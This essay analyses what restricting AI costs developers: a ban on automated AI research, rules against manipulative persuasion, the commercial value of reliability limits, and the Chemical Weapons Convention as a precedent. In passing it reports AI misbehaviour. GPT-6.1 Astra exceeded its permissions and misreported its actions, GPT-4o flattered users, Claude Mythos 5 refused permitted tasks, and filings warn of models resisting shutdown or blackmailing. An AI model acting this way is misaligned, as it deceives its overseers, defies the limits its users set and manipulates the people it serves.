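Most proposals for an international AI project would put all of the most advanced development under its control. MacAskill wants the project to have a monopoly only on training runs that use more than a set amount of computing and aim at AI that can meaningfully automate machine-learning research or chip design, or that can produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could still build other systems, such as one that screens for cancer. Governments would subsidise AI that helps people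 cope with rapid change, for example by forecasting or by finding agreements that benefit both sides.

He suggests two ways to do this. Companies could apply for permission before each large run, and get it if they accepted oversight and agreed not to improve automated AI research. Or governments could require no permission but make it illegal to build a system that was above the threshold and meaningfully improved such research. He considers the second way riskier but less restrictive.

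MacAskill expects companies to comply. Only a handful can afford such large training runs, so inspectors could test the models repeatedly during them or work inside the companies. Executives who broke the rule might go to prison, and he says their companies "could still make major profits via AI that cannot do AI R&D".

He gives no figures for those profits. They would probably be large for a company that sells mostly chat subscriptions. But agents bring in an estimated 40 to 75 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and most of those agents write software. Whether Anthropic could keep that business depends on what "cannot do AI R&D" means.

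### Where does programming end?

A hospital's programmer might ask an agent why the software that reads X-rays has become slow. The agent might find that the software wastes memory on the chip and rewrite part of the code. An engineer at Anthropic could need the same repair for training code. The subject of the request doesn't distinguish the two cases very well, because both concern AI. Banks also train models to detect fraud, and shops train them to predict sales, but few people fear that these models will lead to superintelligence.

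A reader asked MacAskill how to draw a clear line. He had already given a partial answer in the essay, where he compares the ban to the law on financial fraud, which courts can enforce even though no statute describes every possible fraud. The comparison is fair for a company that is trying to build an automated researcher, since its emails and budgets would probably reveal that aim. But a developer could also build one while trying to make the best programming agent for its customers, and a law based on aims would miss this case. If the law instead covered any model that improved automated AI research, it might ban almost every better programming model above the threshold, because each would probably do so to some extent.

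Judging results also requires reliable tests, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Banning the skill or banning its use

A developer could try to remove a model's skill at AI research by filtering machine-learning papers out of its training text. But the filtered models in O'Brien and colleagues' study could still use text they were given, so a good programming agent could probably learn what it needed from a few papers. The developer would therefore have to make the model worse at programming in general. If Anthropic's programming agents became half as useful and revenue from them fell in proportion, the company would lose 20 to 38 percent of its sales.

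The alternative is to let companies sell the same models but forbid them to use AI in their own research. They would lose no sales at first, but their models would improve more slowly. If Anthropic now makes progress twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, then without AI it would progress 1.2 times as fast as before, and improvements that now take a year would take 20 months. Both inputs are uncertain, so this is a rough estimate.

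A ban would hurt customers by making them wait longer for new AI systems. A system that is five years away at today's pace would arrive about three years and four months later than that. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the delay would reduce its value by about 9 percent. The loss would be much larger if AI would otherwise have kept accelerating the research, but a ban would also do the most good in that case.

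A company that accepted such a ban alone would fall almost ten months behind its rivals in a year, because it would make 1.2 years of progress at the old rate while they made two. Anthropic has good reason to fear falling behind, since it earns most of its revenue from its newest models. But that fear is a poor argument against a rule that also applied to all its rivals.

A milder rule would let AI assist with research but require a person to choose and approve each experiment, so the research loop could not run without people. Developers would keep most of their speed, since most of the present gain seems to come from assistance, but the rule would therefore leave most of today's acceleration in place. Developers would give up more speed as agents improved, and METR reports some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role.

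Inspectors could police how a model is used more easily than what it is able to do, because they could see who was using it and for what. METR assessed Anthropic, a company of about 5,300 people, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined spending on agents, changes to the company's code, and data on training. But Anthropic had invited METR and could withhold anything it considered too sensitive. A regulator would need a legal right to the same information, and would have to watch for developers that relabelled research as product engineering or hired contractors to do the research.

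Customers could also keep using commercial agents to improve their own small models, and some would publish what they learned. This gap in the ban would be fairly minor if large experiments matter as much as Erdil and Barnett believe, because few customers could afford to run them.

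## Can dangerous persuasion be separated from marketing and engagement?

Banning the use of AI for AI research would cost developers less than removing the skill from their models. Likewise, banning dangerous uses of persuasion would likely cost them less than removing the ability to persuade, because charities, shops, political campaigns and swindlers all use much the same methods to change people's minds.

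Critics fear that AI will be used for mass political manipulation and fraud, and that people will come to depend on a system that steers them. Meanwhile, companies sell advertising, AI sales agents, companion chatbots that act as a friend or partner, and products tuned to keep people using them.

A chatbot needs the same ability to persuade people for good purposes as for bad ones. A clinic's chatbot might ask a man who is nervous about a vaccine what worries him, pick facts that address the worry and answer his objections. A fraudster's chatbot would do the same to get him to move his savings into a fake fund. The clinic has a better purpose, tells him who is talking to him and sticks to the truth. The listener also matters, since a hard sell for a risky investment is ordinary business with a banker but close to abuse with someone who has dementia.

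### Packing in the facts

The largest experiments on what makes AI persuasive support this. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after talking for about nine minutes with a model that was trying to persuade them. The researchers compared their answers with those of people who had no such conversation.

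Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, while those told to focus on facts and evidence moved it by 10.6 points. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the listener added less than one point, so the experiments give little support to the fear that AI will persuade people by tailoring its arguments to each person.

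Removing the skill would therefore be very expensive. A model seems to persuade mainly by finding a lot of relevant information and presenting it quickly, which is also what students, lawyers and shoppers want from a chatbot. Limiting model size wouldn't help much. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because of their later training, while the researchers predicted a gain of only 3.2 points from using a hundred times more computing.

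Greater persuasiveness did come with some loss of accuracy. Overall, 81 percent of the models' claims were accurate. But when the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was instructed to focus on facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but wasn't significantly more persuasive. A rule requiring truthfulness might therefore hurt an honest seller very little, as long as the model could find enough true things to say.

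### Against debaters and fundraisers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues together, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more.

Speed seems to explain the difference. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers then made the AI write short messages at human speed, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This restriction is the closest anyone has come to directly limiting persuasive ability, but few people would pay for a chatbot that took a minute and a half to write 50 words. A company could apply the limit only to political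 conversations, but a voter who wanted to compare two tax plans would get a slow, short answer.

In another experiment, the AI competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. This ability could help real charities do a lot of good, but fake ones could use it just as well.

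When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, nor was any effect on donations, from the AI or the humans. The researchers had paid people to take part, and everyone communicated by typing, which probably suited the AI better than the canvassers. One chat is therefore unlikely to change an election, but nobody knows what a year of daily conversations would do. Unlike most campaign chatbots, an AI companion or general assistant has the opportunity to talk to someone that often.

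### From advertisements to shopping advice

AI-generated advertisements have had smaller effects. MediaCat's *Disguised AI ads outperform human ones* describes a study of advertisements that ran in late 2023, in which AI-generated images attracted clicks at about the same rate as human-made ones. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) found no significant sales gain in online-retail experiments from AI-written titles for Google advertisements. Both results fit the 2025 persuasion experiments, where a conversation with AI was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a short written message.

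Conversation may therefore be where AI changes marketing most. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 people to choose an e-book from a real catalogue. The researchers randomly picked a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so someone choosing blindly would take a sponsored book 20 percent of the time.

| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
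|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose. But it isn't obvious that the chatbot harmed anyone. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, only about 5 percent of participants in the persuasion groups took the money. A poor choice of novel matters little, though, and the same chatbot could do much more damage recommending mortgages.

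### Rewarding what people like

A system can also learn to steer people without being told to. Meta trained a model to write advertisements using records of which ones people had clicked. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues tested it with nearly 35,000 advertisers over ten weeks in 2024 (*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Advertisers with the new model got 6.7 percent more clicks per view than those with an older AI model that imitated good advertisements. If advertising revenue rose in proportion to clicks, a ban on this kind of training would cost about 6 percent of that revenue.

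In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for side effects of such training. They trained two small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. One model's rate of misleading sales pitches rose from 2.3 to 2.6 percent as it got better at selling. In social media posts, that model's rate of disinformation fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent, while the other model's rate nearly tripled, from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. The evidence that competition makes models dishonest is suggestive but uneven, and the largest percentage increases started from very low rates.

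OpenAI found a similar problem in a product already in use. On April 25, 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. Willison quotes its admission that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

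The withdrawal shows that a developer can remove a harmful style of persuasion and still sell a chatbot. It's less reassuring that OpenAI noticed the problem so late, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A regulator couldn't simply ban training on what users like, because developers rely on people's ratings to make models useful. A more practical rule would require developers to test, before releasing a new version, whether it encourages delusions, anger or dependence.

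### What the money depends on

Advertising is still a small part of the chatbot business. In August 2026, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reported that ChatGPT advertisements were bringing in $1 billion a year at the current rate. That was about 2.5 percent of OpenAI's total revenue, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's Ads Business Alone Hits $1B Annualized Revenue*. Anthropic, which keeps Claude free of advertisements, earned more than OpenAI in the quarter to June, so a leading AI company can manage without them.

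OpenAI's forecasts are much larger. It told investors to expect advertising revenue of $2.5 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The Information reported a slightly higher 2030 forecast of $102 billion, about 36 percent of a projected $284 billion in total revenue, but doubts that anyone can take forecasts that far ahead seriously. An analyst quoted in EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate* expects OpenAI to miss even its 2026 target by a wide margin. But the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

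A rule against dangerous persuasion wouldn't have to ban advertising. OpenAI says its advertisements are always labelled, stay separate from ChatGPT's answers and don't influence them. If that is true, a law that banned paid influence on a chatbot's answers would cost the company nothing today.

Giving up active persuasion could cost a lot of potential revenue, however. In the bookshop experiment, putting sponsored books first raised the share of people who chose them to about 7 percentage points above chance, while active persuasion raised it to about 41 points above chance. If advertisers paid for each extra choice, a chatbot that persuaded customers would earn about six times as much as one that only put sponsored books first. OpenAI will be under pressure to relax its principles if it falls short of its forecasts. But the persuaded participants weren't more likely to keep their books,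 so most of this extra revenue would come from moving sales from one publisher to another, and the economy as a whole would lose very little without it.

The companion market is harder to measure, partly because people also use general chatbots for company. Companion apps would need to earn $400 million a year to equal even 1 percent of OpenAI's annualized revenue in August. Rules against dependence would hurt these apps most, since some of their best customers may be the people who depend on them most.

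For general AI companies, rules on how they use persuasion probably put 0 to 3 percent of current revenue at risk. The upper end is slightly more than OpenAI would lose from a total ban on chatbot advertising. The share could rise to about 9 percent by 2030 if OpenAI's forecast came true and the rules removed a quarter of its advertising revenue.

### Rules that leave the skill alone

The European Union's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that do this by exploiting someone's age, disability or economic situation. The Act's preamble says that lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation, so most marketing can continue.

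This ban covers the fraudster's chatbot, although fraud was already illegal. It probably doesn't cover the bookshop's, because buying a different novel isn't a significant harm. It is also poorly suited to a campaign that nudges millions of voters, mostly with true facts, because no single conversation does much harm. Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, is better suited to such campaigns because it applies to the effects of a whole service. At the end of August 2026 the EU brought ChatGPT under the Act's strictest rules, which require OpenAI to identify and reduce risks to elections and mental well-being, according to Mint's *OpenAI’s ad business hits $1 billion within 200 days*.

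Disclosure laws are cheaper to comply with, but they may not achieve much. Since 2019, California has forbidden people to hide a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive someone into buying something or to influence a vote. This helps people who would end the conversation if they knew they were talking to a bot. But in the bookshop, more than half of the people who were warned and saw the labels still chose a sponsored book.

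Labels can also make harmless advertising less effective. *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* (2025) summarises a study in which people clicked far less often on advertisements labelled "AI-generated". Perhaps a label affects someone glancing at a picture more than someone who has spent ten minutes hearing good arguments. If so, disclosing who paid for an advertisement would be more useful than disclosing only that a machine made it.

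China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect in July 2026, are aimed mainly at dependence. They apply to services that imitate a person's personality and "sustain ongoing emotional interaction" (Just Security). Providers must detect emotional distress, intervene in a crisis and limit excessive use (Xinhua, 2026). They must also give users an easy way to leave (Digital Policy Alert, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*).

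These rules exempt customer service, work assistance, education and scientific research, so they don't affect most commercial AI. The exemptions may also leave some of the danger unregulated. GPT-4o was a general assistant when it began flattering people, and a lonely user can grow attached to a program meant to help with homework. When China published a draft in December 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that it might cover only companions or nearly all chatbots. The final exemptions make the cost more predictable, but regulators must still decide when a helpful assistant has become a companion. Detecting distress also requires a company to analyse very private conversations, which some users won't want.

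### Where is the line?

Critics can reasonably object that no rule can separate persuading from informing. A doctor who explains the risks of smoking does both. Two chatbots could give the same answer, one because it was the best advice and the other because somebody had paid for it, and a regulator who read only the answers couldn't tell which one was paid for.

Consumer law already deals with this problem without defining persuasion. EU law bans misleading and aggressive selling, and considers the likely effect on the kind of people the seller targets. American election law bars foreigners from spending money on elections and requires many political advertisements to identify who paid for them, but it doesn't try to limit how persuasive they are. Courts disagree about difficult cases, but these rules haven't stopped marketing from growing. Jiang and colleagues cite a projection that companies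 would spend $513 billion on online advertising in 2025.

This is a good answer for companies that governments can inspect, but chatbots make enforcement harder. A chatbot can tell each person something different in private, where rivals and journalists can't see it as they would a television advertisement. The people it talks to are unlikely to report false claims, since participants in a study by Hackenburg and colleagues were largely unable to recognise them.

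An inspector would therefore have to examine more than the conversation. In the bookshop, the chatbot that had been told to persuade steered 61.2 percent of people to sponsored books, compared with 26.8 percent for the chatbot without that instruction. An inspector could read the instruction and find the advertiser's payment in the company's accounts. A model that had learned from clicks or ratings to steer people would need no such instruction, so the inspector would have to test whether it favoured whatever earned the company most. Foreign propagandists and criminals won't submit to either kind of inspection, and the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that they wouldn't need a leading model. The researchers had a small open-weight model write at least a dozen possible replies at each turn, then used a second model to pick the most persuasive. That made the small model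 about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

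## Do limits and reliability make AI more valuable to customers?

A restriction can increase a developer's sales. A company that would never give an AI agent free use of its bank account might let it pay known suppliers up to a fixed amount, so the limit would allow the developer to sell more work. If most restrictions had this effect, developers would adopt them without a law requiring it. The evidence supports this effect for limits that protect the customer, but much less for limits that protect other people.

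### Why a buyer might pay for a limit

Companies delegate work when they can tolerate the worst likely mistake. Suppose the wholesaler's agent saves $20 of a clerk's time on each invoice it handles correctly and costs $2 to run. It gets one invoice in 200 wrong, and a mistake costs $10,000 on average because nothing limits how much the agent can pay. Mistakes cost an average of $50 per invoice, so the wholesaler loses about $32 on each invoice the agent handles and will keep the clerk.

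If the wholesaler caps payments at $2,000, mistakes cost it at most $10 per invoice on average, and it gains about $8 per invoice. The clerk still has to handle invoices above the cap, but the developer now has a customer. Without the cap, the wholesaler would break even only if the agent's error rate fell to about one in 560.

If a limit attracted 5 percent more business, f, the collateral loss in the earlier accounting, would be −5 percent. With a direct loss of 3 percent, retained value would be 1.05 × 0.97, or about 102 percent of the value without the limit.

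### The smaller model that people preferred

The best-known example of control making a model more useful is OpenAI's InstructGPT. Its predecessor, GPT-3, continued whatever text it received, so a person who asked it a question might get back a list of similar questions. OpenAI trained the InstructGPT models to follow instructions, using answers that people had written and people's rankings of the model's answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reported that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

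Contractors, not customers, compared the answers, but OpenAI used similar training for ChatGPT, which sold extremely well. The example still only weakly supports restricting capabilities, because the training mostly helped the model do what its user wanted. When the researchers told InstructGPT to write something toxic, its answers were more toxic than GPT-3's.

### A hundred chances to go wrong

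A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate but 27 minutes at 80 percent. Both figures come from the same tasks, mostly in software. Newer models have longer horizons, but the 80 percent horizon is still more relevant to a buyer who needs work done correctly four times out of five.

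Most businesses need a success rate above 80 percent. METR fits a curve that relates success to task length. Extending a curve of that shape through these two figures gives a horizon of about two minutes at 95 percent success. This estimate goes well beyond what the tests can establish, but it suggests how quickly the range of tasks a company can delegate shrinks as it requires higher success rates.

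Small errors also accumulate over a long task. If every step has to succeed and failures are independent, the chance of finishing is the success rate per step raised to the power of the number of steps.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A small improvement in an agent's success rate on each step, from 99 to 99.9 percent, turns it from one that usually fails at a 100-step task into one that usually succeeds. Agents can do better than the table suggests by correcting themselves. If an agent with a 99 percent success rate on each step catches and repairs half its mistakes, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 61 percent.

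Accumulated slips don't fully explain the gap in METR's figures, though. If Opus 4.5 had been equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its 80 percent horizon would have been about 93 minutes instead of 27. Some short tasks must therefore have been hard for it, while it managed some much longer ones. A customer who knew in advance which tasks it would fail could safely delegate a lot more, even if the model never improved. If the customer can't know in advance, the next best option is an agent that honestly reports what it failed to do.

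### What companies and insurers hold back

Surveys from 2025 suggest that companies limited what they let agents do because they worried about reliability. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan et al., 2025) found that reliability was the biggest difficulty for people building agents. A survey of 300 American executives that spring by PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, found that 38 percent trusted agents with data analysis but only 20 percent trusted them with financial transactions, where a mistake is harder to undo. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so these surveys are better evidence of what worries buyers than of how much work they delegate now.

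Insurers have been cautious too. Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adopts them can exclude harm caused by a business's chatbot from its ordinary liability cover. But in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover for AI errors through Lloyd's of London. The policy could pay out if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 percent to 85 percent. Insurers can price this risk because they can measure the chatbot's normal error rate and cap the payout.

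Much larger losses are harder to insure. CBS News reported that Anthropic told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. It is also unclear who would pay for smaller losses. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic expects that customers might sue it over an agent's actions even if they had set up and supervised the agent. Until courts settle who is liable, both buyers and sellers have reason to want agents that can do only limited damage.

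A good safety record may also help a developer pass a large company's purchasing checks. Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude* claims that Anthropic's governance and published safety research have made it the default choice in finance, law, defence and healthcare. But Inter Capital is writing for investors, and the same page also attributes Claude's popularity to its coding skill, so this is weak evidence that safety persuades companies to buy.

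### The model OpenAI didn't release

In September 2026 OpenAI gave up sales of a more capable model because it couldn't rely on the model's behaviour. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October to do complex tasks with little human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model sometimes exceeded its permissions without checking back, and didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations (The Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

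Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model was also less prone to "laziness", or giving up when a task got difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Customers would have liked the persistence, but a customer who can't trust an agent's account of a job has to check the work, which uses up some of the time the agent saved.

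OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, so its next Astra model was delayed by between two and a half and seven weeks, depending on when in October it would have released the earlier model. Customers may have lost very little by waiting, since IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that the new model was better at professional work than GPT-6 Astra and 20 percent cheaper per token.

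The episode shows that a developer will sometimes delay a product over behaviour that also matters to its buyers, but not that buyers demanded the delay. OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems that summer, and another incident could have led to lawsuits or new laws even if every customer had been happy with the model.

Anthropic also treats misbehaviour by its models as a business problem. The first of the 88 risks in its prospectus is a warning that its models have taken harmful actions nobody directed, Mint reported. If the company discovers a dangerous ability only after release, it may have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", according to The New Republic.

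Anthropic expects the market to reward reliable and trustworthy AI but says it is unclear how much money its safety spending will make, according to Hindustan Times' *May resist shutdown, mimic blackmail, hide info*. In one week in July, safety work used about 6 percent of Anthropic's research computing power.

The incidents have not driven its customers away either. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that for every $100 customers spent on Claude a year earlier, the same group was spending roughly $900 by September 2026, counting those who had left or cut back. They might have spent even more on a better-behaved model, but buyers seem willing to tolerate a good deal of misbehaviour if the product is useful and most of the harm falls on others.

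### A safeguard that customers rejected

The dispute over Anthropic's 30-day data-retention rule for Fable 5 is probably the best test of how buyers react to a safeguard that protects other people. The rule covered customers' prompts and the model's answers. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that the rule overrode contracts in which Anthropic had agreed to keep no data, and that customers could not opt out. Businesses with such contracts could accept the rule or stay with an older Claude model.

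Many customers objected to Anthropic's data retention policy. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on secret puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it didn't want to expose its questions. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes retention and price as the two big issues Anthropic had to fix. Anthropic later listed the policy as a risk to its success, especially if its rivals promised to keep no data, according to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. thezvi places this discussion on page 49 of the prospectus and lists retention as one of several reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, so the policy's own effect on sales is unknown.

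In August, OpenAI announced a system for monitoring its most advanced models without keeping customers' prompts or the models' answers, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. Anthropic announced an alternative within a month and began introducing it in November. Business customers now store the records on their own servers for 30 days, and Anthropic's automated systems occasionally check for signs of a cyberattack.

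Competition therefore pushed both companies to find a cheaper safeguard, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep f low. But the new version may protect outsiders less well. When Anthropic's system detects a problem, it notifies the customer and alerts Anthropic, which can't read the underlying records. That works if a criminal has stolen an honest customer's account. But if the customer is the attacker, the system notifies the attacker, and Anthropic has to decide what to do without seeing the evidence.

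### Refusals and less restricted rivals

Refusals of harmless requests are rare on average, but they can count against a model when buyers compare products. In November OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. The organisers left nine of the 122 tasks, about 7 percent, out of Fable's score because a fallback model had handled them. IBTimes UK doesn't give the reason for the switch, but requests blocked by Fable's safeguards have gone to a weaker model since its launch. OpenAI also estimated that Astra cost about a twentieth as much per task, a difference that would probably matter more to most buyers than either company's safeguards.

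A cautious model can also be unreliable. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, Claude Mythos 5 sometimes refused permitted tasks or tried to negotiate their scope, according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (2026). Anthropic was concerned that a model that acts on its own judgement in this way is harder to predict. A buyer can plan around a fixed rule that blocks all payments above $2,000 much more easily than around an agent that occasionally refuses a payment as unethical.

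The American government is a more extreme example of a buyer rejecting restrictions. Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the president ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and the Defense Department designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic warned investors that this could cause "material revenue losses", according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). A federal court in California ruled in August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Few other customers can punish a supplier like this, so the case is weak evidence about ordinary buyers, but it shows that a developer can lose a very large account because of its limits.

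### Who pays to protect a stranger?

Buyers want reliability because they suffer when it is missing. A hospital will pay more for an agent that never deletes a patient's records. It has almost no reason to pay more for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a nerve agent, since its own purchase hardly changes the chance of an attack. If a model without that safeguard were 1 percent cheaper and otherwise identical, every hospital would save money by choosing it. The hospitals might all prefer that every model had the safeguard, but none of them can bring that about by paying extra for its own, whereas a rule that binds every developer can.

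Making developers liable for harm to third parties would give them a reason to prevent it, and they could pass the cost on to customers. This works for damage a company can pay for, but it works badly for a catastrophe, because a bankrupt company can't compensate the victims and insurers may be unable to cover the rest. Developers can also be blamed for one another's failures. Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any advanced AI could lead to public backlash and sweeping regulation across the industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careless developer would therefore bear only part of the commercial damage it caused, which gives careful developers a reason to want common rules.

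The two interests overlap most on limits for agents. An agent that stays within its permissions is safer for the customer and for the people whose systems it might otherwise break into, so developers can expect to recover some of the cost of those limits in sales. But customers will pay for limits only until their own losses become tolerable. The wholesaler's $2,000 cap protects its bank balance but would not stop the agent from breaking into a supplier's computer to find a missing invoice.

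## What does the Chemical Weapons Convention show about restricting a slice of an industry?

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997 and joined by nearly every country, bans chemical weapons but lets companies keep making toxic chemicals for plastics, medicines and inks. It is probably the best precedent for the claim that governments can restrict a dangerous slice of an industry and leave most of the business alone.

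### A ban on purposes, then a list

The *Chemical Weapons Convention*, published and overseen by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against poisons or law enforcement. The same rule covers precursors, the chemicals from which someone could make a toxic one. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Because of it, the ban still applies if a weapons maker switches to a chemical that no list names.

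The types and quantities must also fit the purpose. A laboratory that studies antidotes can justify a few grams of nerve agent but not 50 tonnes. Inspectors can measure what is in a tank, and the quantity gives them evidence of the purpose, which they can't observe directly.

The treaty also has three lists, called schedules, which determine how closely inspectors watch a chemical. The schedules do not define what a chemical weapon is, according to the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*. A chemical's schedule depends on how dangerous it is and how much commercial use it has. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that have been used as weapons, or could be, and have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but that companies don't make in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers dangerous chemicals that companies may make in large quantities.

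| Group | Limit on quantity | A site declares its activity above | Inspectors can visit above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 1 tonne per country, for all these chemicals together | 100 g a year for research or medicine | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2 | None | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | None | 30 tonnes a year | 200 tonnes |
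| Unscheduled organic chemicals | None | 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The Convention sets a hard cap only on Schedule 1 chemicals. A country may use them for research, medicine or protection, and must make most of them at a single small facility whose reaction vessels hold no more than 100 litres each. Companies can make as much of the other chemicals as they can sell for permitted purposes, provided they report it. The last row covers factories that make no listed chemicals. The UK government's *OPCW inspection guidance 2016* explains that these factories are included because their equipment is versatile.

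The thresholds depend heavily on what industry needs. Phosgene was one of the main poison gases of the First World War, but plastics manufacturers use large amounts of it, so the convention puts it on Schedule 3 and lets a factory make up to 30 tonnes a year without declaring it.

Even the strictest schedule, Schedule 1, hindered some legitimate uses. Countries had to give 30 days' notice before sending each other any Schedule 1 chemical, including tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a natural poison, for medical tests. In October 1999, two and a half years after the treaty took effect, the members dropped the waiting period for such medical shipments of up to 5 milligrams.

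### What an ink maker has to do

Thiodiglycol is a solvent in some inks and a precursor of mustard gas, so it is on Schedule 2. A company that mixes 12 tonnes of it into ink each year would exceed both the 1-tonne threshold for declaring this chemical and the 10-tonne threshold for inspection.

The company has to tell its government where the plant is, who owns it, how much thiodiglycol it bought and used, and what it made with it. The government passes this on to the OPCW within 90 days after the year ends. It must also send a forecast at least 60 days before each year begins. If the company switches to another solvent, it still has to file declarations until the plant has gone three years without exceeding the threshold.

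Inspectors can arrive with 48 hours' notice, stay for up to 96 hours and come back once in the same year. They compare the company's records with its declaration, look at the tanks and pipes, and take samples to check for scheduled chemicals the company hasn't declared. The company can sell thiodiglycol only to buyers in countries that have joined the treaty. Its ink customers generally have nothing to declare, because the treaty mostly exempts mixtures that contain little of the chemical.

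A plastics factory that makes 50,000 tonnes of phosgene a year faces lighter rules. It reports its output as a range, from 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes, instead of an exact amount. Inspectors must give five days' notice and normally leave within 24 hours. If the factory bought its phosgene instead of making it, it wouldn't have to declare the chemical.

A company that stays below the Chemical Weapons Convention's thresholds doesn't have to file declarations, but it still may not use any amount of its chemicals to make a weapon.

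### Why the industry agreed

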